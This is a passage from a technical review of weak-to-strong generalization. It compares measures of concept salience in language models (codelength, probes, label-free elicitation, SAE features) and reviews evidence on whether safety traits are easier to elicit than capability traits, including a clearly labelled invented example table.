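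A copy of the model with random weights is a useful control. Its activations still carry information about which words are in the text, so an SAE trained on them may learn features for common words. If a concept is as prominent in the random model as in the trained one, its prominence comes from the text and the SAE rather than from pretraining.

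## Which measures predict elicitation by weak labels

No published study seems to have run all four measures on the same concepts and tested which predicts what weak labels elicit. Some researchers have correlated one measure with the outcome of fine-tuning on correct labels, while others have made a change that should make a concept more salient and recorded the effect. Codelength has the most support as a predictor. The evidence for prompting accuracy is indirect, and there is almost no evidence for label-free recovery or prominence among SAE features.

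### Codelength and what fine-tuning picks up

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, start from a puzzling error by BERT, an older language model. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT wrongly concludes that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The fine-tuning data favored the shortcut of relying on shared words, but 10% of the examples with such overlap contradicted it.

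Their hypothesis is that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses. One is the evidence against the rival, which is the share of training examples that have the rival feature without the intended one. The other is how easy the intended feature is to extract compared with the rival, measured by online codelength:

relative extractability = L(rival) / L(intended)

They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers. The rival feature was whether a sequence contained a 2. The correct label depended on another feature, such as whether the sequence contained a 1 or whether its first and last numbers were equal. At first, half of the 200,000 training examples had both features and half had neither, so either feature alone predicted every label. They then replaced up to 50% of the examples with sequences that contained a 2 but had the label 0.

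When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, a small network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the rival feature. When the intended feature was having the same first and last number, the network kept relying on the rival even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. But the experiment tested only easy and very hard features, with a relative extractability of about 1.3 for the easy one and 0.002 or less for the three hard ones. The labels for having the same first and last number took about 398,000 bits to send, twice as many as guessing would have taken, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted.

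Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network on 20 datasets of generated English to recognize grammatical sentences. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the rival was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. They report statistically significant correlations that support the hypothesis.

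This outcome differs from elicitation by weak labels because every training label was correct, so an example with only the rival feature was evidence against the rival. A weak supervisor that relied on the rival would mislabel that example, making it evidence for the rival. The predictor is also similar to the outcome, because the researchers computed codelength by training classifiers without freezing any weights. A model that learns a feature quickly in one fine-tuning run will probably do so in another, so the correlation may be weaker for a linear probe on frozen activations.

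*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document-search systems, also describes codelength as predictive of whether a model takes shortcuts. It cites a 2022 finding that how easily gender could be extracted predicted gender bias in two tasks, classifying biographies and working out whom a pronoun refers to. However, how easily a feature can be extracted does not always match how much a model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to measure how easily a probe could extract two biases, one toward overlapping words and one toward negation. As its title states, methods meant to stop models from relying on a bias made the bias easier to extract. Codelength may therefore predict what a pretrained model will adopt without showing what a fine-tuned model uses.

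### Predicting the student's error without labels

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) predicts the outcome closest to elicitation by weak labels. It uses the representations of a weak supervisor and a student to predict the student's error after the supervisor trains it. Let y be the list of n correct labels. The matrix P_w keeps the part of a labelling that a linear classifier on the supervisor's main representations can fit, and P_s does the same for the student. In practice, the main representations are roughly the directions with the highest variance.

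The part of the labels that the supervisor misses is (I − P_w)y, where I is the identity matrix. The student reproduces only the part of this error that its own main representations can fit. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model is then approximately

‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

In a toy example, the supervisor's main feature mixes the correct answer with an unrelated signal, while the student's main feature is the correct answer. When 60% of the mixture's variance comes from the correct answer, the supervisor's mean squared error is about 0.4 and the student's is about 0.16. The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, but no prominent direction in its representations corresponds to the unrelated signal, so it doesn't reproduce that part of the supervisor's error on new examples.

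If this theory is right, elicitation depends on how prominent the supervisor's mistakes are as well as how prominent the concept is. The theory also gives a reason to expect the share of variance, one of the scores for prominence among SAE features, to have some predictive value. Nobody seems to have tested this with SAE features.

Xue and colleagues drop y to get a metric that needs no labels, the norm of P_s(I − P_w), which bounds the gap for any labelling of a given size. They computed it for 150 small supervisors on predictions about molecules, 22 supervisors on moral judgments, and 28 supervisors on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In all three settings, a lower value was associated with lower student error. For reading comprehension, the metric tracked student error even among smaller supervisors, where supervisor size predicted that error poorly.

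Every comparison kept the student and the dataset the same and changed only the supervisor. The metric therefore ranks supervisors, whereas research on salience has to rank concepts. Without labels, the metric can't rank concepts on shared texts, because two labellings of the same statements, such as one for truth and one for political leaning, get the same value. An experimenter with correct labels could put y back into the formula and compute a separate prediction for each concept. Alternatively, Xue and colleagues suggest computing the metric only from directions that represent a particular topic, such as honesty.

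### How well two measures agree

If different measures capture the same property, they should at least rank concepts similarly. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison of such measures in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. For each of several factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, they fit a linear map from the model's activations for the subject to its answer. In OLMo 3 7B, the map gave the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for capitals but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers.

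They wanted to predict these differences without using the relation. Their "entity lens" estimates what the model would say about a subject after the neutral phrase "is known for". Across 28 relations, the linear map tended to work better when the lens ranked the model's answer higher (rank correlation 0.74). Facts that a subject readily evokes therefore tend to be easy to decode.

The outside check was how often the model mentioned the correct answer when it wrote freely about each subject. Across 14 relations, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens placed the answer in its top five (p = 0.033). With so few relations, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.85, so the two measures might agree closely or hardly at all.

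Some disagreements have identifiable causes. The model named a star's constellation in 48% of its texts, but the lens ranked the constellation in the top five for only 6% of stars. Many of these stars have confusing names. For "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned words about machining, because CNC also stands for computer numerical control. For the gender of a first name, the linear map worked much better than the lens predicted. Few people would say a name is "known for" its gender, but the map has only two possible answers.

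Neither measure involves labels or training, and a fact about an entity differs from a yes-or-no concept. In the same study, the number of training documents that mention the answers to a relation had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how well the linear map worked. A measure of salience should therefore do better than a simple count of how often a concept appears in the pretraining text.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that activations carry information that wording doesn't. It found that activation similarity was a better predictor than text similarity of which prompts would bring back a behavior that training had suppressed.

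### Raising salience on purpose

A salience measure can correlate with elicitation by weak labels because some concepts are easier for a model in every respect. Interventions avoid this problem by changing the salience of one concept and comparing the model with and without the change.

In one of two experiments, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the final activations of a strong base model, using correct labels for several language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on weak labels and trained new probes, again with correct labels. These probes reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap, and were noticeably more accurate than the answers of the model fine-tuned on weak labels. The weak labels had evidently made the correct answers easier to read from the activations,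 even where the model's output still followed those labels.

Here weak labels raised a concept's salience, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Any measure meant to predict the effect of weak labels therefore has to be taken before the model is given them. The probes also measured accuracy with plenty of labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the concept became learnable from fewer.

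The other experiment was the extra next-token training on ChatGPT conversations, described earlier, which raised PGR on the chatbot ratings by roughly 10–20%. The training text included both good and bad conversations, and the supervisor didn't get the extra training. The training was meant to increase salience, but Burns and colleagues don't report a probe or prompting score from before and after it, so no measurement links the rise in PGR to salience. They also don't report a control with the same amount of unrelated text, which would show whether the subject of the conversations mattered.

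A third intervention changes only the prompt. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ask how best to spend a fixed labelling budget. They set the price of a correct label at $1 in a fictitious currency and usually set the price of a weak label at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels from a half-billion-parameter model and then on correct labels. Averaged over five language tasks, the best use of the money depended on the budget:

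| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| $64 or less | Weak labels only |
| $256 to just under $1,024 | A large number of weak labels and some correct ones |
| $1,024 or more | Correct labels only |

They then put two labelled examples before every training and test item. This raised average accuracy on three of the tasks from 70% to 75% at a budget of about $65. The best strategy at that budget was to buy only weak labels, so the examples directly improved what weak labels elicit. The gain was smaller at larger budgets, with none at $257, two points at $1,025 and one point at $4,097. Weak labels in the prompt worked about as well as correct ones.

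Mallen and Belrose think the prompt probably helps by making the task more salient in the model's activations, though they didn't measure this. The prompt can't have helped by showing the model how to write its answer, because they gave the model a new output layer for classification. It may still have helped by showing where each question ends and the proposed answer begins. An experimenter could test the salience explanation by counting how many labels a probe needs with and without the two examples in the prompt. If salience is the cause, the prompt should help most on the tasks where it lowers that number most.

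The budget experiment also suggests measuring salience by the budget above which it is best to buy only correct labels. This budget should be lower for more salient concepts, because the model should need fewer correct labels to learn them, as long as the weak labels for each concept are about equally good.

### Prompting and model size

Burns and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks, across models of different sizes. With correct labels, zero-shot prompts and prompts with five examples did poorly at most sizes but much better in the largest models, where five examples became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Similarly, prompting with five weakly labelled examples worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning that also rewarded the student for confident answers, even when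 they contradicted the supervisor, still generally did better than prompting.

On the language tasks, prompting accuracy and PGR both rise with model size. This fits the idea that concepts become more salient in larger models and so easier to elicit, but larger models also improve in many other ways. The PGR trend did not hold in chess, where PGR fell as the student grew with the supervisor held fixed, although a larger model presumably represents good moves at least as well. Comparing concepts within one model would provide much stronger evidence than comparing models of different sizes.

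There is some theory on how much salience should matter compared with the quality of the labels. In the framework of Somerstep and colleagues, the strong model relabels the data after reading n weakly labelled examples in its prompt. The part of their error bound that comes from inferring the wrong concept is

Σ (α_k / α*) e^(−nρ), summed over the wrong concepts k

where α* is the prior weight of the intended concept, α_k is the weight of a wrong one, and ρ describes how informative the weak labels are. The examples needed to make this term small grow only with the logarithm of the prior odds, but they grow in proportion to 1/ρ. Suppose an experimenter wants the term below 0.01. Raising the prior weight from 1% to 10% cuts the required number of examples by about a quarter. For a biased supervisor, ρ depends on the square of how closely its answers line up with the correct ones, so halving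 that quantity quadruples the number. The formula is an upper bound for a simplified model, and it assumes the prior instead of measuring it. It still suggests that differences between supervisors could easily hide differences in salience.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures can disagree because they give the model different hints about which concept to use. A label-free method can recover a concept even when zero-shot prompting is at chance, as on GSM8K, where zero-shot prompting scored 48% and ICM reached 77%. ICM puts many items and the model's own answers into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer the task from a single question. In such a case, the low zero-shot score probably reflects the prompt rather than low salience. Fine-tuning on weak labels also shows the model many items, so the label-free result should better predict what those labels will elicit.

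A probe can also find a concept that ICM misses. For example, a probe could probably learn from a handful of labels whether a poem mentions the sun, but ICM didn't find this concept when the prompt asked which poem was better. The probe has labels that indicate the concept, and ICM had nothing equivalent. Weak labels also indicate the concept, though less reliably. A few might be enough if their errors are random, so in this case the probe should better predict whether weak labels will elicit the concept.

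Prompting can also succeed where a linear probe does badly. A model may work out whether a solution is correct only when asked, so its activations on the solution alone contain little for the probe to detect. Memorized benchmark items could produce the same pattern. Adding the question of correctness to the text before collecting activations would distinguish these cases, because if the model computes the answer when asked, the probe should then do better on new items as well.

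When a probe can learn a concept from few labels but no SAE feature matches it, the cause is probably the SAE. The concept may be too rare in the SAE's training text, or more specific features may have absorbed it. Neither problem affects the model being fine-tuned. When a concept has a strong SAE feature but a probe needs many labels to learn it, the feature may cover only the most typical cases.

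All four measures leave out the supervisor. A student chooses between the concept and the supervisor's habits, so a good predictor should take both into account. The ratio that Lovering and colleagues used can do this with one change:

R = L(weak labels) / L(correct labels)

Both codelengths come from the same probe on the strong model's activations, before any fine-tuning. If R is well above 1, the correct labels are easier to learn than the supervisor's labels. If R is below 1, the student will probably copy the supervisor.

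Suppose 1,000 correct labels take 300 bits to encode (an invented number) and the weak labels are 75% accurate. If the errors are random, even a probe that knows every correct answer needs about 811 bits to encode the weak labels, so R is at least 811/300, or about 2.7. If the supervisor instead makes errors on long texts that the probe quickly learns to predict, the weak labels might take only 150 bits, and R would be 0.5. The concept is equally salient in both cases. Xue and colleagues' theory and the earlier results on random and predictable errors suggest that R should predict PGR better than L(correct labels) alone, but nobody appears to have tested this.

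### The experiment that would decide

A direct test would run all four measures on a set of concepts in one base model, then train the model on weak labels and see which measure best predicts the outcome. The table shows invented results for eight concepts, each with weak labels that are 65% accurate. "Probe labels" is the number of correct labels a linear probe needs to get most of the way to its best performance. "Label-free" is the accuracy of a method that uses no labels, "SAE F1" is the score of a probe on the best few SAE features, and "People" is the accuracy of human annotators, used as a proxy for difficulty.

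| Concept | PGR | Probe labels | Zero-shot | Label-free | SAE F1 | Ceiling | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 16 | 66% | 68% | 0.66 | 91% | 90% |
| B | 0.70 | 12 | 78% | 82% | 0.51 | 92% | 85% |
| C | 0.62 | 45 | 57% | 84% | 0.81 | 94% | 82% |
| D | 0.55 | 30 | 74% | 52% | 0.76 | 89% | 93% |
| E | 0.45 | 60 | 71% | 76% | 0.37 | 86% | 87% |
| F | 0.35 | 400 | 63% | 50% | 0.58 | 82% | 70% |
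| G | 0.25 | 110 | 50% | 72% | 0.70 | 80% | 78% |
| H | 0.10 | 240 | 53% | 61% | 0.44 | 84% | 74% |
| Rank correlation with PGR | | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Ranks are safer than raw values here, because a label count and an F1 score have different units and no reason to be related by a straight line. To get the rank correlation, the experimenter ranks the concepts on both columns, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each concept, and computes

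ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of concepts. For the probe, a lower count means a higher rank. Its squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/504 = 0.88.

With eight concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 for p to fall below 0.05. Of the four measures, only the probe reaches this threshold. Because the experiment tests four measures, a careful analysis would require p below 0.0125. That raises the threshold to about 0.86, which the probe still reaches.

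But the ceiling has a correlation of 0.83 with PGR, nearly as high as the probe's. Perhaps the model is simply better at some concepts, and this makes them easier for a probe and for weak labels alike. A partial correlation removes the part that the ceiling explains:

ρ(x, y | z) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²))

In the table, the probe's count also has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the ceiling. Controlling for the ceiling therefore reduces the probe's correlation with PGR from 0.88 to 0.66, and controlling for human difficulty as well reduces it to 0.51. Each control also raises the threshold for significance, which is about 0.75 with one control and 0.81 with two, using the usual approximation, which is slightly lenient for samples this small. Both controlled correlations fall below their thresholds, so the evidence for the probe is inconclusive.

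The correlations also depend on the choice of outcome. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats a strong model that received no weak supervision. In their experiments, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on weak solutions to mathematics problems often made it worse. If the outcome in the invented table is the student's gain over its own zero-shot accuracy, the correlation for zero-shot prompting changes from 0.64 to −0.64. Part of this reversal is arithmetic, since a high zero-shot score leaves less to gain. Researchers should choose the outcome before they see the results, and PGR is the better choice for comparison with existing work.

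Eight concepts are too few, because an experiment of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.7 more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation requires about 14 concepts, or about 31 if the true correlation is 0.5. Testing four measures requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises these numbers to about 19 and 42. Showing that one measure is better than another takes even more concepts. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6 would take roughly 50 to 100, depending on how closely the two measures agree.

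Noise makes this worse. If 60% of the variation in measured PGR is real and 80% of the variation in the predictor is real, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.55. Each PGR should therefore be averaged over several training runs, and the predictor and the outcome should come from separate test items, so that a few odd items can't affect both. Running the same concepts on several models helps average out noise, but it doesn't add new concepts, and results for the same concept, such as truth, in two similar models aren't independent.

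The work would still be manageable with models of the size that Mallen and Belrose used. Forty concepts would take 360 fine-tuning runs, with three runs each of a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model for every concept. Many concepts can share the same texts, since one collection of statements can be labeled for truth, political leaning, topic, tone and tense. Sharing texts also keeps their length and style the same across those concepts.

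An intervention would give stronger evidence from fewer concepts. The experimenter makes two copies of the base model, gives one extra next-token training on text about a concept, and gives the other the same amount of unrelated text. The experimenter then computes all four measures and the PGR for both copies. Each concept is its own control, which removes fixed differences in difficulty between concepts, although the ceiling still needs measuring in both copies. If PGR is higher with the relevant text for all eight concepts, p is below 0.01, while seven out of eight gives p = 0.07. The best predictor is the measure whose change most closely follows the change in PGR across concepts. If PGR rises while a measure stays the same, either the text helped other than through salience or that measure fails to detect the change in salience.

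## How safety traits rank against capability traits

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of safety traits and capability traits in one base model. Existing results come from different models, datasets and methods, and their rankings conflict. With weak labels, chatbot ratings score well below language tasks. With no labels, everyday moral judgment scores slightly above school mathematics, though one probe-based method reverses that order. Some everyday moral concepts seem easy to elicit, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that safety traits are more salient than capability traits.

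### Weak labels on language tasks, chess and chatbot ratings

Burns and colleagues tested all three kinds of task with one family of base models. On the 22 language datasets, plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% in the largest students. In chess, it recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors and sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The share recovered fell as the student grew if the supervisor stayed the same. On the chatbot ratings, fine-tuning usually recovered around 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

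The language datasets don't test only capability, so these results don't cleanly rank safety below capability, even though the most safety-related task is at the bottom. Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS and cover questions such as whether an excuse is valid or whether a judgment of someone's character is correct. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether results were better or worse on the moral datasets than on the science questions.

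The order also depends on the training method, so a PGR of 10% is not a fixed property of the trait. Rewarding students for confident answers raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student. In chess, first training two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the one below, helped. This did little for the language tasks and nothing for the ratings. Combining the extra next-token training with early stopping made the ratings results competitive with those for language and chess, but the early stopping used the true labels, which is cheating.

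PGR also depends on the student model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports average PGRs for several students of the same GPT-2 supervisor. With plain fine-tuning, the average was 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 17% for one with 8 billion and 30% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. When two studies use different models, a 20-point difference in PGR between a safety trait and a capability trait may be due entirely to the models.

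### Why chatbot ratings are a poor stand-in for safety

OpenAI collected the ratings by having people compare several replies to the same message. Their preferences can depend on accuracy or tone as easily as on harm. The dataset combines several others, so how much each of these factors matters probably varies within it.

The published overall PGR is compatible with safety being either the most or the least salient concept in the dataset. Suppose 10% of the pairs are decided by safety and the rest by other qualities, and that the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model 70% on both kinds. A student that recovers the whole gap on the safety pairs and nothing elsewhere scores 61% overall, for a PGR of 0.1. A student that recovers nothing on the safety pairs and 11% of the gap elsewhere also has a PGR of 0.1.

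*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests weak supervision in GPT-2 and Pythia models using CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmlessness alone, in which the preferred reply is the more harmless one. It uses three sets of 4,000 reply pairs, one for training on the original labels, one for the weak model to label and one for testing. To compare harmlessness with a capability, an experimenter could add pairs in the same format whose replies differ only in whether the mathematics is right.

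### Direct tests of weak supervision on safety traits

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium. On the first task, recognizing unsafe requests, the supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.18. When several supervisors voted on the labels, the student improved slightly, to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors had improved more.

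The 6,421 unsafe requests came from existing safety benchmarks, while ChatGPT wrote the 5,047 safe ones. Many of the safe requests read like essay assignments, such as one about the cultural significance of music festivals. A model could separate the two classes by recognizing that style, without representing harm at all, so the PGR of 0.18 may reflect the salience of style rather than harm.

For toxicity, Ye and colleagues trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 to continue sentences from the web and had an automated service score the results from 0 to 1. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. They report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. By their own formula, the share recovered is

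(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) ≈ 0.63

Even the corrected figure is hard to interpret, because much of the sample text is barely coherent. One of the student's continuations includes the words "i am a black knight in the face of the world". Nonsense like this can score low on toxicity even if the model did nothing to avoid toxic content. The same study also tested a legal task, judging whether a passage from a privacy policy is relevant to a question. The student improved on its supervisor there too, but the results appear only in a chart, with no PGR to compare with the other two.

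One advantage of these experiments is that GPT-1 and GPT-2 predate ChatGPT, so their pretraining text can't have included ChatGPT's refusals. But the models are so small that they may barely represent the concepts, and a low PGR in GPT-2 is weak evidence about a current base model.

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student model inherits good properties not specified in its labels. The researchers mainly used 14-million-parameter Pythia models as supervisors and 410-million-parameter ones as students. In the fairness test, the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers compared how often the models predicted this for men and for women. With ordinary training, the student was as unfair as its supervisor. Penalizing unfairness in the supervisor's training made both models fairer, but the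 student became fairer than the supervisor only when the researchers penalized unfairness in its training too.

Robustness transferred more easily. On film reviews rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, students were more accurate than their supervisors even with ordinary training. With extra robustness training for the supervisor, its accuracy reached 72% and the student's reached 75%. On texts altered to fool the model, the same kind of training raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the student was no longer more accurate.

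Privacy never transferred from the supervisor to the student. With privacy training for both models, an attacker could get the supervisor to reproduce 14% of the text of real company emails and the student to reproduce 26%. Larger models memorize more, and even the ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap for weak labels to close.

The weak labels in this study favored robustness over fairness and privacy, so the results don't show that fairness and privacy are less salient. The labels described income or sentiment and did not specify fairness or privacy. Sentiment labels do specify the behavior that the robustness test measures, which is accuracy on harder inputs. This makes robustness a capability trait in this study.

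There is less evidence from larger models trained on preferences. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives an example about a lethal poison, in which ChatGPT judged only two models' replies safer than the one the dataset prefers. One model was trained on correct labels and the other with the paper's own method, which combines several weak supervisors. A single example can't show how much of a gap weak labels close.

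### Moral judgment without labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions in four base models: two Llama 3.1 models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. With zero-shot prompting, the smaller Llama was only slightly better than chance and the larger one was about 75% accurate.

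The study also used 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS. It has no capability task, but Wen and colleagues applied ICM to school mathematics using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which allows a rough comparison.

| Task for Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgment | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and justice (two datasets) | about 58% | about 80% |
| Correctness of mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 77% |
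| Utilitarianism: which of two situations is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

The four moral datasets average about 76.5%, almost exactly the score for mathematics, but everyday moral judgment and utilitarianism are 26 points apart. Moral judgment is evidently too broad to have a single rank. The order of the moral datasets is more consistent than the order of morality and mathematics, since everyday judgment scored highest and utilitarianism lowest in all four models. In Mistral 7B, ICM reached 96% on everyday judgment and 60% on utilitarianism.

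The moral and mathematics figures are only loosely comparable, because the moral figures are the accuracy of ICM's labels, while the mathematics figure is the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on such labels. The moral tasks also lack a proper ceiling, because Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned chat models rather than the base models on the human labels. There may also be shortcuts in ETHICS, since EleutherAI's small supervisor was nearly perfect on three of the ETHICS datasets.

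Another test used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Zero-shot prompting failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases with base models and 9.9% with chat models, compared with 4.1% for ICM. But the expected answer appears to be "True" for every statement, and mutual predictability favors giving every item the same label. A model that labeled every statement "True" would make no errors, regardless of what it understood about rights. The statements are also ambiguous. Someone could deny that women have a right to equal pay because the law in some country doesn't grant it. All the models made significantly fewer errors when the wording was "should have the right", so some of the failures probably concern facts about the world rather than values.

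### The assistant trained on ICM's labels

The result that most directly suggests an advantage for safety comes from a much larger model, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4. Using a version of ICM adapted to long texts, Wen and colleagues had this model label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which teaches the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. They trained a second assistant the same way, but its reward model learned from the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. A third reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, scored both assistants.

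The two assistants did equally well on average, but the ICM-trained one scored higher on chat and safety, and the human-supervised one on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. This alone could explain the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICM's labels are 80% accurate for both safety and mathematics, while human labels are 75% accurate for safety and 90% for mathematics. ICM would then win on safety and lose on mathematics, even though it brought out both concepts equally well. The comparison ranks ICM against human labellers on each trait, so it does not rank the traits against each other.

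The results for the reward models are also less favorable. With 5,000 labels and Claude Sonnet 4, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% accuracy on a difficult set of chat comparisons and a set of mathematics comparisons, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. Yet the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat, so what an assistant learns evidently depends on more than how accurately its reward model ranks replies.

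Safety wasn't a listed subject of the reinforcement learning either. The prompts covered mathematics, code and following instructions, so the higher safety score had to come from habits that carried over. A habit of caution might raise that score even if the model were no better at recognizing harm. The score also came from a single automated judge.

### Probes and prompts disagree

There is less evidence from inside base models. The GPT-J probes described earlier suggest that base models have a direction for truth, and the contest between toxicity and sexual explicitness suggests one for toxicity, but neither result shows whether a probe needs fewer labels to find a safety trait or a capability trait. No published study seems to have drawn label curves for both kinds of trait in the same base model. Comparing SAE features wouldn't easily settle the question, because whether an SAE has a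 refusal feature, for example, may depend on how often refusals occur in its training text.

The CCS scores that Wen and colleagues report allow one rough ranking. Taking 50% as chance, one can express each score as a share of what reference labels gain over chance:

share = (CCS accuracy − 50%) / (accuracy with reference labels − 50%)

The share for mathematics is 17 / 28.1, or about 60%, compared with 31% for truthfulness and 19% for the more helpful and harmless reply. Mathematics ranks well ahead even though its score comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the others come from the 70-billion-parameter one. If model size were the main influence, mathematics should rank last. With ICM in place of CCS, the shares are 96%, 97% and 116% respectively, so the ranking almost disappears.

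Few-shot prompting gives a different order again. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, random labels worked almost as well as good ones for the helpful and harmless replies, but not for mathematics. The model needed less help to find the safety-related concept, but its accuracy on the replies is low even with good labels, so there was less accuracy to recover.

The following table brings the main results together.

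| Measure | Trait and dataset | Model | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Mixed language tasks (22 datasets, 4 on ethics) | GPT-4 family | PGR often above 0.5 for the largest students | Charts hide which datasets concern ethics |
| Weak labels | Best move (chess puzzles) | GPT-4 family | PGR from about 0 to above 0.4 | Written moves instead of yes-or-no answers |
| Weak labels | Preferred reply (ChatGPT ratings) | GPT-4 family | PGR about 0.1 | Safety mixed with accuracy and style |
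| Weak labels | Unsafe requests (AdvBench, S-Eval, ChatGPT) | GPT-2 | PGR 0.18 | Different sources for the two classes |
| Weak labels | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | PGR 0.63, recalculated | Incoherent output |
| ICM | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | Smaller model than for the next two rows |
| ICM | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | Consistency check reveals part of the answer |
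| ICM | Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | Two traits in one label |
| ICM | Moral judgment (ETHICS) | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% to 86% | Possible shortcuts |
| ICM, then reinforcement learning | Chat and safety against mathematics and code (RewardBench) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Above human-supervised twin on chat and safety, below it on mathematics and code | Quality of human labels may differ by subject |
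| CCS | Mathematics, truthfulness, helpful and harmless replies | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 60%, 31% and 19% of the gain from reference labels | Different model sizes |
| Ambiguous prompts | Toxicity, correct answers, entailment | GPT-3 | Chosen over rivals 46%, 38% and 32% of the time | Model may be unable to judge the concept |

### Are safety traits more salient?

The best argument that safety traits are more salient than capability traits is that ordinary text contains far more about lying and harm than about technical problems. A model can better predict the next sentence of a story if it can identify which acts the characters will disapprove of. On this view, everyday moral judgments should be easier to elicit than more technical moral comparisons, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that order in all four models. The ICM-trained assistant's high safety score is also consistent with this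 argument.

But the moral items may be easier to judge than the mathematics items. In one moral item, the task is to decide whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat. ETHICS includes only cases on which annotators largely agreed, for example four out of five. The mathematics items are solutions written by language models, and a wrong solution can look right until the last line. If people found the mathematics items as easy to judge as the moral ones, the order might change.

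The pretraining data may also have included some of the moral answers. The longer everyday cases in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The models in the study are also recent enough for their pretraining text to include conversations with chatbots, so their moral judgment may partly reflect how earlier assistants were trained.

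Another difficulty is that the reference labels for safety traits are human opinions. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, without claiming that they were right. A model that predicts what a typical crowdworker would say gets a perfect score on such a dataset, whereas in mathematics, correct labels would reveal that it was predicting opinions rather than correct answers. Burns and colleagues worry that human opinion will be a particularly salient competing concept in future models, so some of the apparent salience of safety traits may actually be the salience of human opinion.

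When researchers can separate truth from a competing concept, truth is often less salient, as it was compared with political leaning. This isn't limited to safety traits, because a professor's opinion also pulled most methods away from the correct mathematics solution. The pattern counts against the idea that a concept is more salient because developers care about it or because people often write about it, though people also write a great deal about politics.

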